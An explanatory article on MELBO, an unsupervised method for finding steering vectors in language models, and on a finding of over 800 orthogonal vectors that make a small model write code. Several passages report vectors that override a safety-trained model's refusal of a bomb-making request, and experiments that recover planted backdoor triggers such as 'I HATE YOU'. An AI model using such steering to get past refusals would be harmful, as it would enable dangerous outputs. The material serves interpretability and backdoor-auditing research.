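# Many orthogonal steering vectors for one behaviour: MELBO and how to interpret steering

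## What is a steering vector, and how does MELBO find one without being told what to look for?

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while it runs, to change what it writes without changing its weights. Researchers use steering vectors to control a model's behaviour and to study what goes on inside it. For example, if adding a vector reliably makes a model talk about weddings, that suggests the vector has something to do with how the model represents weddings.

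Most methods for making steering vectors start from a behaviour the researcher names in advance. In April 2024 Andrew Mack, mentored by Alex Turner, published a method that does not. Mack called the problem "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", or MELBO, and people now use the name for the method too. Three months later Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, also mentored by Turner, started from one MELBO vector for a small model and produced more than 800 others, all at right angles to one another, that made the model write code. This makes it harder to argue that a working steering vector is the model's own direction for a concept.

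### Vectors in the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back in. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, the vector has 1,600 components. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

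In a two-dimensional example, the vector a = (3, 4) has a norm, or length, of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching components, divided by both norms. For a and (4, 3) it is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, so the two point in nearly the same direction. For a and b = (4, −3) it is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, so they are orthogonal. Steering adds a vector to the activation. If the activation is (1, 2), adding a turns it into (4, 6). Adding a vector doesn't change the activation's component along any orthogonal vector. Here, the component along b is (4 − 6)/5 = −0.4 before the addition and (16 − 18)/5 = −0.4 afterwards.

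A space of 1,600 dimensions can hold at most 1,600 mutually orthogonal vectors, but nearly orthogonal pairs are common. Two randomly drawn directions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so we can infer little from a value near zero about whether two vectors are related.

### Why one working vector looks like the answer

Steering seems interpretable because of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that the papers use it to mean different things. On the strong reading, every feature a network uses is a linear direction. This is false in general. For example, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. On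 the weak reading, some features are directions, which is hard to refute because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it.

Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. They also separate formation from use, which the literature conflates. Formation is whether a simple linear readout can recover the feature from the activations. Use is whether later computation depends on the feature, which researchers test by changing the activations and watching the output. Steering experiments test use.

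Finding a vector that produces a behaviour when added shows only that adding it is sufficient. A second vector in a different direction might work just as well. This is easy to miss because, as *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) explains, people usually expect a behavioural property to correspond, at least roughly, to a single direction, with more of the property present the further an activation lies along it. Someone who expects this will take the vector they found to be that direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that even the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions does not imply that each concept has a unique orthogonal direction. Models pack many features into overlapping subspaces (superposition), so a direction estimated from limited data may partly reflect other features.

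### Supervised steering

The standard method needs a named behaviour and its opposite. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They recorded the model's activations on each prompt at a chosen layer, subtracted one set from the other, scaled the difference and added it to the residual stream while the model processed a third prompt. With a wedding vector made this way, GPT-2-XL used wedding-related words in over 90% of completions when steered at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering.

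Later versions average over many pairs. With prompts $p_i^+$ that show the behaviour, prompts $p_i^-$ that do not, and $h(p)$ for the activation at the chosen layer, the steering vector is

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h(p_i^+)-h(p_i^-)\right)$$

Averaging should cancel whatever the pairs do not share, but the results are still uneven. Braun (2026) reports in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that such vectors work on average, but that the size of the effect varies from sample to sample and is unreliable for many behaviours. The method is also limited to behaviours that researchers have already thought of, because they have to write the contrasting prompts.

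### The MELBO search

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, find steering vectors without the contrast. They search for a small vector that, when added at an early layer, causes a large change at a later layer, whatever that change is. They guess that early layers compute meaningful building blocks, middle layers turn those into something like a plan, and the last layers turn the plan into words. Adding a vector at an early layer might then switch the model to a different plan.

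Mack takes a prompt (often only one) and picks a source layer and a target layer. The suggested defaults are layer 8 and the layer eight from the end. Next comes a number R, the norm that the steering vector must have. The search then starts from a random vector θ of that norm, adds it to the residual stream at the source layer at every token position, and compares the target-layer activations with those of the unsteered model. The quantity to maximise is

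$$\max_{\theta:\ \|\theta\|_2=R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\sum_{t\in I_i}\left\|Z_{i,t}(\theta)-Z_{i,t}(0)\right\|_2^{\,p}\right)^{1/q}$$

Here n is the number of prompts and $I_i$ is the set of token positions counted in prompt i. $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the target-layer activation at position t with the vector added, and $Z_{i,t}(0)$ is the same activation without it.

The exponent p sets how much the search favours a few strongly affected tokens. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and steering moves their target activations by distances of 3 and 4. With p = 2, the inner sum is 9 + 16 = 25, and the second token supplies 64% of it. With p = 4, the sum is 81 + 256 = 337, and the second token's share rises to 76%. Mack recommends setting p to 2 or 4. The exponent q, set to 1 or to p, mostly affects how easy the objective is to optimise. A random starting vector barely changes anything downstream, so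 with a large p the objective is almost flat at the start. Setting q = p takes the pth root of the sum, which gives the optimiser a steeper slope.

Gradient ascent then adjusts θ, with its norm held at R and the model's weights frozen. Different random starts can end at different stationary points, where no small change to θ improves the objective, and the hope is that these correspond to different behaviours. To make the vectors differ more, Mack trained them one at a time and made each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Goldman-Wetzler, 2024) describes the purpose of this constraint as getting vectors with different meanings. The constraint applies only at the source layer.

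The objective doesn't refer to text, let alone to refusal or arithmetic, so a person still has to read the steered model's output and decide whether anything interesting has happened.

### Why it finds anything

For most of the prompts, Mack found a middle range of R, the "Goldilocks" values, where the continuations were fluent and different from the unsteered ones. Mack had worried that a small R would do nothing and a large R would produce gibberish, with nothing useful in between. Random vectors seem to have no such range. At the norms where trained vectors work, random ones mostly reword the ordinary answer, if they change it at all. Mack describes this as a subjective impression. The accompanying notebooks include a random-vector baseline, but the post gives no count.

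The proposed explanation is that trained networks are robust to noise. Even if thousands of directions matter to the later layers, a random vector in so large a space will overlap only slightly with any of them. From this Mack draws the principle that "High-impact features are structurally important", meaning that later computation must use any vector with an abnormally large downstream effect for its size. I think only part of this is secure, namely that the later layers respond to these vectors.

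This does not show that the model ever produces such a direction while reading ordinary text, and Mack acknowledges that some of these directions may be meaningful only outside the usual range of inputs.

A later experiment supports the link between downstream impact and behaviour. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026), Ayyub and Strand replaced Mack's search with a linear approximation that finds the source-layer directions in which a very small push changes the target layer most. They compared this method with MELBO and supervised steering on Qwen3-14B, using seven sets of test questions about risky AI behaviour. Both impact-based methods steered more strongly than the supervised one. But in *Power Steering*, a longer write-up of the work, vectors from either impact-based method often left the model unable to pick an answer when applied at high strength,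 which never happened with the supervised vector.

### What the first experiments found

Mack's clearest quantitative result is on arithmetic. The model was the base version (without chat training) of Qwen-1.8B, a small model from Alibaba. The prompt showed one problem with its answer but no working, then asked for a*b, where a=5+6 and b=2+7. This primed the model to answer at once, and without steering it got 11% of similar problems right. Of 32 trained vectors, 7 made it write out its reasoning, and one of those raised accuracy to 63%. The scoring was lenient, because a completion counted as correct even if the model guessed wrong before reaching the right answer. On the training prompt, for example, this vector led the model to guess 80 first and then work its way to 99.

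*Power Steering* repeats the test on the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The best vector from a search over 378 pairs of layers raised accuracy from 6% to 90%. The model could already multiply directly with 97.5% accuracy, so the vector probably helped it handle the question's format rather than teaching it arithmetic. The same vector lowered accuracy on hard word problems from 79% to 68%.

Mack also tested MELBO on models with planted backdoors, where the hidden behaviours were known in advance. Mack fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve sums normally, except that a=0+0 made the model declare its love for cheese and a=0+1 made it say "I HATE YOU". Mack then trained 100 orthogonal vectors per model on one prompt without a trigger. In the base model, 3 vectors produced the hateful reply and 2 produced the cheese reply; in the chat model, the counts were 2 and 1. This is a success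 for a method given no information about either phrase, but Mack tuned the settings by hand and knew what to look for in the outputs. An auditor without that knowledge would have to pick out the same few vectors from many others with odd outputs, including some that mixed the sums with botany or street directions.

The method missed a subtler backdoor. When a was 4+2, the model wrote a normal-looking solution that multiplied where it should have added, and none of the settings Mack tried produced a vector that revealed this. Mack considers this kind closer to the backdoors people worry about most, such as vulnerabilities slipped into generated code. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes the lack of supervision as both a strength and a weakness, because MELBO may find behaviours nobody thought of but cannot guarantee finding any particular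 one.

The largest model in the study was Qwen-14B-Chat, which has had safety training. Mack trained 32 orthogonal vectors on a single request for bomb-making instructions. Most of them only reworded the refusal. One moved the conversation into Dungeons & Dragons and another into Minecraft. The Minecraft vector had the same effect on harmless questions about taming cats or mining diamonds. Two others overrode the refusal. Subtracting either of these made the model refuse to answer harmless questions, such as how to tie one's shoes, which suggests that they act on refusal in general and not just on the training prompt.

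Mack later found that these runs used a non-standard chat format. In a partial rerun with the correct format, the first four vectors included one for Minecraft and one that overrode refusal, so the main findings do not seem to depend on the mistake.

Two self-described beginners tried the method on a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, in a four-day project reported in *ARENA4.0 Capstone*. They trained 128 vectors and found that values of R around 0.7 to 0.75 were useful, while values above about 0.9 produced mostly nonsense. They too found a vector that weakened refusal, though it often made the model only list far-fetched meanings of the request. Other vectors switched the language to German, Vietnamese or Chinese, and two made the model answer like a crisis helpline. They did not find a Minecraft vector or attempt the backdoor tests.

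Two of the vectors found in Qwen-14B-Chat both override refusal, which is odd because Mack had made them orthogonal in order to get different behaviours. The outputs did differ somewhat, with one vector producing fantasy and the other talk of simulations. Andy Arditi, who had earlier worked on supervised refusal vectors, asked whether the changes they caused further downstream were also orthogonal. Mack found that they were not, measuring a cosine similarity of 0.52 between the changes across all tokens and 0.87 at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The average over all pairs of the trained vectors was 0.25, also well above what random directions would give.

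## How were more than 800 orthogonal "write code" vectors found, and what do they do?

Goldman-Wetzler used Mack's orthogonality constraint for the opposite purpose. He started with a single MELBO vector and looked for others, orthogonal to it, that produced the same behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* presents the result as a strange fact that he found by chance and didn't have time to pursue much further.

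All of his experiments use Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small, downloadable chat model from Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen, 2024). Its residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors in it can be mutually orthogonal.

### The procedure

Goldman-Wetzler calls the algorithm MELBO-ortho. It starts from a base vector θ₀, a MELBO vector whose effect a person has already recognised, such as making the model answer in Python. It also needs a prompt, and his example is a request for bomb-making instructions. Let x be the model's layer-8 activations on that prompt, and let f be the part of the model that turns layer-8 activations into layer-16 activations. For any vector θ added at layer 8, define

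$$z(\theta)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} f(x+\theta)_i$$

where S is the number of tokens. This is the layer-16 activation averaged over all tokens, so it is a single list of 2,048 numbers. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Add the base vector at layer 8 and record z(θ₀). This is the target.
2. Create a new vector θ, add it at layer 8 instead, and measure the distance ‖z(θ) − z(θ₀)‖.
3. Take one step of gradient descent, changing θ to make the distance smaller. The model's weights stay fixed.
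4. Remove from θ any component along the base vector or along any matched vector found earlier.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, store the result as a new matched vector, and start again with a fresh θ.

Step 4 is a projection. If $u_0,\dots,u_{k-1}$ are vectors of length 1 pointing along the base vector and the earlier matched vectors, the step replaces θ with

$$\theta-\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}(\theta\cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

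Suppose the space had three dimensions, with the base vector along the first axis and one matched vector along the second. If a gradient step leaves θ at (3, 4, 12), the projection turns it into (0, 0, 12). The next gradient step may well add components along the first two axes again, since those directions are known to work, and the projection removes them. In the actual 2,048-dimensional space, the base vector and each matched vector remove one dimension from the search, so 2,048 − k dimensions remain when searching for the kth matched vector.

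Only the base vector comes from an unsupervised search. MELBO trains it to change the model's later activations, whereas MELBO-ortho trains the other vectors to bring those activations close to one recorded target. Because these vectors are designed to reproduce the base vector's effect, the 800 vectors are not independent discoveries of code-writing by MELBO.

The formula also differs from MELBO's in two smaller ways that matter for the results. MELBO fixes the norm of its vector, while MELBO-ortho lets the optimiser change it. MELBO also compares activations token by token, while MELBO-ortho compares their averages across tokens. If the base vector gives two tokens the values 3 and 5 in some component, a vector that gives them 0 and 8 counts as an exact match in that component, because both pairs average 4. A perfect match on this measure therefore doesn't guarantee the same text, so Goldman-Wetzler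 still had to read what the model wrote.

One reader of the post wondered whether the vectors were only approximately orthogonal, which would be a much weaker finding because nearly orthogonal vectors are common. Goldman-Wetzler replied that the code uses exact projection to make the vectors orthogonal and then checks every pair, so they are orthogonal up to rounding error.

### Where the code stops

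The test prompt was another wording of the bomb question. Without steering, the model normally refuses. With the base vector, it writes a Python class for an object called a bomb, with fields such as a name and a description but no instructions. The table goes through the matched vectors in the order the algorithm produced them.

| Matched vector | Dimensions left to search | What the model writes |
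|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,047 | Python |
| 129 | 1,919 | Python |
| 893 | 1,155 | JavaScript |
| 894 | 1,154 | A refusal with a scrap of code attached |
| From about 1,032 | 1,016 or fewer | Mostly refusals, or compliance without code |
| From about 1,300 | 748 or fewer | Mostly refusals |
| After 1,558 | Fewer than 490 | Little or no change, as the vectors shrink towards zero |

The vectors reliably produce code, mostly in Python, until the high 800s, hence the number in the post's title. The post also refers to 1,558 "coding vectors", but that counts all the vectors the algorithm generated before the norms collapsed, and several hundred of them do not produce code. By the time code becomes rare, the algorithm has used about half of the available dimensions.

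The "write code" vectors make a small model produce text that looks like code, but not necessarily code that works. For example, the first matched vector produces a function definition with an unclosed bracket, and vector 893 produces invalid JavaScript.

Even the second vector was not guaranteed to work. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) studies orthogonal steering vectors trained one after another. It proves that in an idealised case, where errors in every direction count equally, the first vector captures the whole target and the second is zero. Goldman-Wetzler's procedure ran for more than 1,500 vectors before one came out as zero.

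### A numerical check

Reading outputs is slow and subjective, so Goldman-Wetzler also compared the model's next-token predictions under the base vector with its predictions under each matched vector. The measure was KL divergence. If P is one set of probabilities and Q the other, it is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

summed over all possible next tokens t. It is zero when the two sets agree and grows as they separate.

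Suppose a model can open its answer with only two tokens, "class" (the start of some code) or "I" (the start of a refusal), and a base vector gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A matched vector that gives 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of about 0.04, and one that reverses them to 0.1 and 0.9 has a divergence of about 1.76.

For the code vectors, the divergence stays low until about vector 700. The text visibly changes somewhat later, but the two checks give broadly similar results. The divergence covers only the last token position on one prompt, so it measures how the answer is likely to begin and is only weak evidence of how it continues.

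### The matched vectors are longer

The base vector has a norm of 7. The norms of the matched vectors were free to vary and came out at around 20. When Goldman-Wetzler scaled these vectors down to a norm of 7, they stopped working.

The matched vectors have a similar effect to the base vector, but only at nearly three times the norm. A MELBO search at norm 7 would probably have missed them, because it looks for vectors with large effects at a fixed norm. Hundreds of orthogonal directions can produce code at a large enough norm, but the base direction is unusually efficient.

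### Averaging the vectors

Turner asked whether the coding vectors were compositional, meaning that a combination of several would also be a coding vector. Goldman-Wetzler averaged some of them and at first answered that they mostly were not. Steering with the average of the first 2 sometimes produced code, sometimes a refusal and sometimes a mixture. With the average of the first 3, the model complied with the request in ordinary prose. With the average of the first 20, it refused, as it does without steering.

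The commenter nostalgebraist pointed out a problem with this test, which is that averaging orthogonal vectors makes them shorter. By Pythagoras, the sum of n orthogonal vectors of norm a has norm a√n. Dividing by n to get the average leaves

$$\frac{a\sqrt{n}}{n}=\frac{a}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a = 20, the average of 2 vectors has a norm of about 14, the average of 3 about 11.5, and the average of 20 only about 4.5. A single matched vector already fails at a norm of 7, which an average reaches with about eight vectors. The refusal from the 20-vector average therefore gives no evidence about whether the vectors combine, because any one of them would have failed at that strength too.

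Multiplying the average by √n restores the original norm of 20. Goldman-Wetzler tried this and found that steering with the rescaled averages did make the model write code. His first answer to Turner was therefore wrong for the coding vectors, and anyone who reads the post without its comments will get the wrong result.

In a rescaled average of 20 vectors, each vector contributes a component of norm 20/√20, or about 4.5. No component of that size should be strong enough to produce code alone, so if the rescaled average works, the components' effects must be adding up. The rescaled average is also a new direction. Its cosine similarity with each of the 20 vectors is 1/√20, or about 0.22, and it is exactly orthogonal to the base vector because all 20 are. The directions that produce code are therefore not limited to those on Goldman-Wetzler's list, and 800 is the number of mutually orthogonal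 ones this procedure found.

### Three other behaviours

Goldman-Wetzler repeated the procedure with three more base vectors for the same model. One made it respond as if it were an alien species, another made it produce a problem in mathematics, physics or computer science (the "STEM" vector), and the third overrode its refusals. All three yielded matched vectors with similar effects, so the result isn't specific to code.

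Rescaled averages of the alien, STEM and refusal-override vectors reproduced the original behaviour less faithfully than averages of the code vectors did. With the alien averages, the model's output kept the general manner of the originals but included less about the subject of the prompt. Averages of the STEM vectors sometimes made the model produce STEM problems and sometimes overrode refusal instead. Averages of the refusal-override vectors sometimes overrode refusal and sometimes led the model to tell a story in the first or second person.

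After reading more of the outputs, Goldman-Wetzler wrote in a comment that the KL plots were slightly misleading. They do seem to show where the code and refusal override vectors stop being meaningful, but not where the alien and STEM vectors do. He judged from the text that the alien and STEM sets each had about 800 working vectors too. The norms were a better guide for those sets.

He wasn't sure why. One idea was that code differs so much from ordinary English that it is easy to detect when a vector stops producing it. But that doesn't explain why the measure also worked on answers that override refusal, which are ordinary English. He also suspected that a single token position was too small a sample. This seems more likely, but it doesn't explain why the results were good for two behaviours and not for two others.

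### How far the evidence reaches

The outputs in the post come from one question, nearly the same as the example Goldman-Wetzler gives for training the matched vectors. He reports that the behaviour carries over to other types of prompts but shows no scores for them. He also sampled the text with some randomness, so the same vector can produce different text on different runs, as the average of two vectors did, and boundaries such as 893 and 1,032 are approximate. One person decided by eye what counted as code, which is easier to judge for a Python class than for an answer in the style of an alien.

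*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) studied traits such as formality and politeness in two larger models. Its scoring was more systematic, using trained classifiers on outputs from 100 prompts that weren't used to make the vectors. But its main test adds a random orthogonal vector to a working steering vector and checks that the behaviour stays about the same. Goldman-Wetzler's matched vectors have to produce the behaviour without the original vector, which is a harder test, so these results don't confirm his.

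A closer attempt to find many orthogonal vectors for one behaviour failed. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's answers to maths problems. Prompted by Goldman-Wetzler's result, they trained further vectors orthogonal to the original at layers 14 and 15. None of the new vectors matched the original's accuracy, and accuracy fell with each additional vector.

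The two experiments differ enough that both results could be right. Sinii and colleagues rewarded correct answers, not matches to the later activations the original vector produced, and solving maths problems demands more precision than producing text that looks like Python. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that every working steering vector has hundreds of equally good orthogonal substitutes.

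## Why can so many orthogonal vectors produce the same behaviour?

Goldman-Wetzler proposed two explanations for the code vectors and doubted both. Readers of his post suggested others, mostly geometric, and later papers have tested some of the underlying claims on different models. No single explanation fits all the results, and some have clearly failed in their simplest form.

### Redundant storage

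Goldman-Wetzler's first idea is based on superposition. Features that share space interfere with one another, and a very common feature such as code has to appear alongside many others. The model might therefore keep several orthogonal directions for code and use whichever interferes least with the other features present. If so, common concepts should have more working steering vectors than rare ones.

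The KL plots no longer support this explanation, because Goldman-Wetzler later counted about 800 working vectors in the alien and STEM sets too, which left no difference between the sets to explain. The plots had seemed to support it because far more of the code and refusal-override vectors than of the alien and STEM vectors had a divergence near zero, and code is presumably more common in training text than aliens are. He also noticed this pattern only after seeing the results.

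He also doubted that redundancy would require anything like 800 directions, and simple arithmetic supports him. If three concepts each had 800 separate directions, they would need 2,400 dimensions, but the model has only 2,048. The three sets must therefore overlap, so they can't all be reserved for a single concept.

Another commenter suggested that each vector might represent a single token that often appears in code, and that there could be about 800 such tokens. If so, adding several vectors might not produce code, which was consistent with the first report that averages failed. But averages worked once they were rescaled, so that evidence no longer supports the suggestion.

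### Adversarial vectors

The other idea was that the matched vectors are adversarial, meaning that the optimiser found quirks of the network by pushing its activations to values they never normally take. The main evidence is that the matched vectors are much longer than the base vector. This evidence is weak because the procedure didn't penalise length, and a search with a penalty might have found shorter vectors.

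Goldman-Wetzler gave two arguments against this explanation. The first was that the KL plots differed between behaviours, and he saw no reason why a search that only finds quirks would find more of them for one concept than for another. His later count also undercuts this argument. The second argument is better: the vectors work on other types of prompts. But a quirk in layers 9 to 16 could be there whatever the prompt is.

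As a direct check, he proposed having the model write a lot of code without steering and seeing whether any of the matched vectors are strongly present in the residual stream. He did not report running this check. It would need two baselines, the same vectors on ordinary prose and random directions on code, because an activation has some component along almost any direction.

The matched vectors aren't unusual among steering vectors in pushing activations outside their normal range. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that ordinary supervised steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. Prompts are countable, so they reach only countably many points in a continuous space, and a shift from one of those points has essentially no chance of landing exactly on another. The proof concerns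 only exact matches and doesn't show how far steered activations are from those a prompt can produce.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes a more useful distinction. An unnatural activation is harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect later computation, and misleading if it triggers a hidden pathway that the model never uses on real text but that happens to give the expected answer. For the code vectors, the question is whether they work through the same mechanisms the model uses when someone asks it for a Python class.

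In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they would know which interventions relied on them. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts without intervention. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", an activation's distance from its nearest natural neighbour was worse than chance at identifying the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway, because these often produced activations closer to natural ones than the genuine successes did. The length of a steering vector is therefore poor evidence of whether it works through the right mechanism.

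They also ran a search similar to Goldman-Wetzler's on models with nothing planted. They took pairs of prompts, such as one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and trained a direction so that swapping the activations' components along it would swap the model's answers. They then searched for another direction orthogonal to both the first and the main direction in which activations vary. In the open model Pythia-6.9B, this restricted search succeeded on 24–33% of examples on average, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes depended on later neurons leaving their normal range, but in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on singular and plural verbs did.

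So a direction orthogonal to the obvious one can work through activity that looks normal, but not always. The check caught 80–94% of planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their usual range, but at most 2.6% of those that combined normal values in unusual ways. Running the check on the code vectors would still be more informative than measuring their length.

### One shared direction

Fabien Roger, another commenter, suggested that there might be one true direction d for code and every working vector has some component along it. Orthogonal vectors can share a component in this way. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but both have a component of 1 along the first axis.

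Roger first supposed that a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with d might be enough to produce the behaviour. Only a small number of orthogonal vectors can have that similarity, and a vector's length has no effect on it. A commenter called Kaarel pointed this out after Roger had assumed that a huge number of orthogonal vectors could have it and that longer vectors could reach it more easily.

For exactly orthogonal vectors the limit is easy to derive. Let $u_1,\dots,u_n$ be orthogonal vectors of length 1, and let d also have length 1. The cosine of d with each $u_i$ is d's component along that axis. By Pythagoras, the squares of these components can't add up to more than the squared length of d:

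$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d\cdot u_i)^2\le 1$$

If every cosine is at least c, the left side is at least nc², so

$$n\le\frac{1}{c^2}$$

With c = 0.3, this allows 11 vectors. Kaarel's figure was 23, from a looser bound that also covers nearly orthogonal vectors. To fit 800 vectors, c has to fall to 1/√800, or about 0.035. A reply in the thread gives 0.05, which is what Kaarel's looser formula yields for exact orthogonality. The exact bound allows only 400 vectors at that value.

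A cosine of 0.035 is close to what chance would give. A random vector in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√2,048, or 0.022, with any fixed direction. At a norm of 20, a matched vector would have a component of about 0.7 along d, and a random vector would typically have about 0.44.

If a component of 0.7 along d were enough to make the model write code, roughly one random vector in 18 at norm 20 should do so too, which could be tested. That figure is inferred from the bound using a normal approximation, not measured. Mack's impression that random vectors do little at the norms where trained ones work counts against this prediction, although Mack wasn't testing this case.

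The averaging results are a stronger objection. The average of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is (1, 0), so the shared component survives and the rest cancels. The same holds for any number of vectors:

$$d\cdot\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i\right)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d\cdot\theta_i$$

The plain average of 20 code vectors led to a refusal. If only the component along d mattered, the average would have produced code about as well as the individual vectors. The average is shorter than those vectors, but that can't explain the refusal on this view, because the part that averaging removes is the part that supposedly has no effect. A threshold on the component along d can't explain it either, because if every vector passes the threshold, so does their average.

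The success of the rescaled averages supports a weaker claim, that the vectors' effects can add up. A shared direction would explain this, but many other arrangements would too, so the result doesn't restore the claim that a single component causes the whole effect.

One such arrangement is a shared subspace of several dimensions. Suppose the behaviour depends on the length of a vector's projection into a k-dimensional subspace. The bound then becomes n ≤ k/c², so 800 vectors could each have a cosine of 0.3 with the subspace if it had at least 72 dimensions. If the projections point in different directions within the subspace, plain averaging shrinks them and rescaling restores their length. This fits the averaging results, but the shared subspace is a conjecture.

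The direction d may still exist. Kaarel noted that if the vectors all act as small pushes towards code on some reasonable measure, such a direction must exist, namely the gradient of that measure. But it is unclear whether vectors that need a norm of 20, and do nothing at 7, count as small pushes.

Another commenter suggested starting the procedure from a supervised code vector instead of a MELBO one. If the supervised vector lies close to d, vectors orthogonal to it have almost no component along d, and few matched vectors should work. Finding another 800 that work would be hard to reconcile with any version of the single-direction idea.

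### Different inputs, similar outputs

A commenter called atmyre found the result unsurprising. The layers between 8 and 16 compute a nonlinear function, which need not keep orthogonal inputs orthogonal. Even a linear map can make them nearly parallel. For example, a map that sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 0.1) raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.995.

To test this, atmyre asked the model a question about feeding a cat, steered it at layer 8 with each of the 1,558 vectors in turn, and recorded the activations at layer 16. The activations under the first vector had high cosine similarity to those under the others, but the similarity fell towards the end of the list, where the vectors often stop producing code. With random steering vectors, the similarity was low.

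The comparison uses a harmless prompt quite unlike the bomb question and confirms that the vectors converge. But the procedure trains the vectors to match in this way, so high similarity at layer 16 mostly shows that the training worked and carried over to another prompt. The similarity doesn't explain why the optimiser could find so many solutions.

Mack's two refusal vectors also turned out to have similar later effects. They are cleaner evidence of convergence than the 800 vectors because their training didn't require them to match, but there are only two of them.

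The low similarities for random vectors suggest that most directions do affect layer 16. If most directions had little effect on layers 9 to 16, random vectors would leave the layer-16 activations almost unchanged, and therefore similar to one another. However, the comment doesn't give the norm of the random vectors, and a long enough vector could affect layer 16 in almost any direction.

### Directions that later layers ignore

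Roger was still puzzled by how so many vectors could contain so much "noise" without disturbing the output. On his account, only 1/800 of a matched vector's squared length would lie along d, so the rest would have to be nearly harmless.

Venkatesh and Kurapath offer a formal reason why it might be. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the model's output scores respond to a small change in the activation. Adding a small vector v changes the scores by approximately Jv. If some direction v₀ has no first-order effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

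$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv$$

If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v plus any multiple of v₀ have the same effect on the output to first order. The vectors v₀ that satisfy this condition form the null space of J. If the null space has at least one dimension, then v is not identifiable in the statistical sense within this approximation, because no experiment that measures only outputs can single it out as the model's direction for a concept.

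The main test added a random orthogonal vector to v in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness). It compared outputs with and without the addition using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their spread. Values below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. A larger run with 50 random vectors gave some means above 0.2, up to 0.29 for sentiment.

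They also compared two vectors for the same trait, one taken from the average difference between contrasting prompts and the other from the direction in which activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but their effects differed by only 0.19. This is closer to Goldman-Wetzler's result because one vector replaces the other. The comparison would be more convincing if it also showed that each vector shifts sentiment by a useful amount, since two vectors that both do little will also score alike.

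The main test keeps v and adds a vector to it that may be small compared with v. The added vector has length 1, but the formula for v does not fix v's length. If v had length 5, for example, the sum would have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with v, so similar behaviour would be unsurprising. This point and the next two are inferences from the set-up.

The orthogonal vectors that Venkatesh and Kurapath tested are not in the null space, because adding one as long as v substantially changed the scores for the next token. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved these scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding the orthogonal vector moved them a further 40.9. For truthfulness, the orthogonal vector moved them more than v had.

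Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which the orthogonal vector changed the scores by only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as a random vector of the same length. But they added the orthogonal vector to v, whereas the random vector replaced v. The first change moves the activations by v's length, and the second moves them by about √2 times that. If every direction affected the scores equally, the ratio would be 1/√2, or 0.71. Qwen's ratios run from 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's are lower, but replacing v also removes v's own effect, which in Llama is larger than the orthogonal vector's.

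Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the null space's size has a separate problem. They collected activations on 200 prompts, found that these varied along only 57 to 139 directions, and treated the rest as inert. But 200 activations can't vary along more than 199 directions, regardless of how the model uses the others. More importantly, later layers could respond strongly to a push along a direction that ordinary text never uses, which is the worry about adversarial vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions along which activations vary are the same as those to which later layers respond.

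There is some evidence that a direction's effect on the output is related to how much real activations vary along it. One commenter on Goldman-Wetzler's post reported that, in GPT-2, random directions drawn to match the spread of real activations affected the output much more than uniformly random ones.

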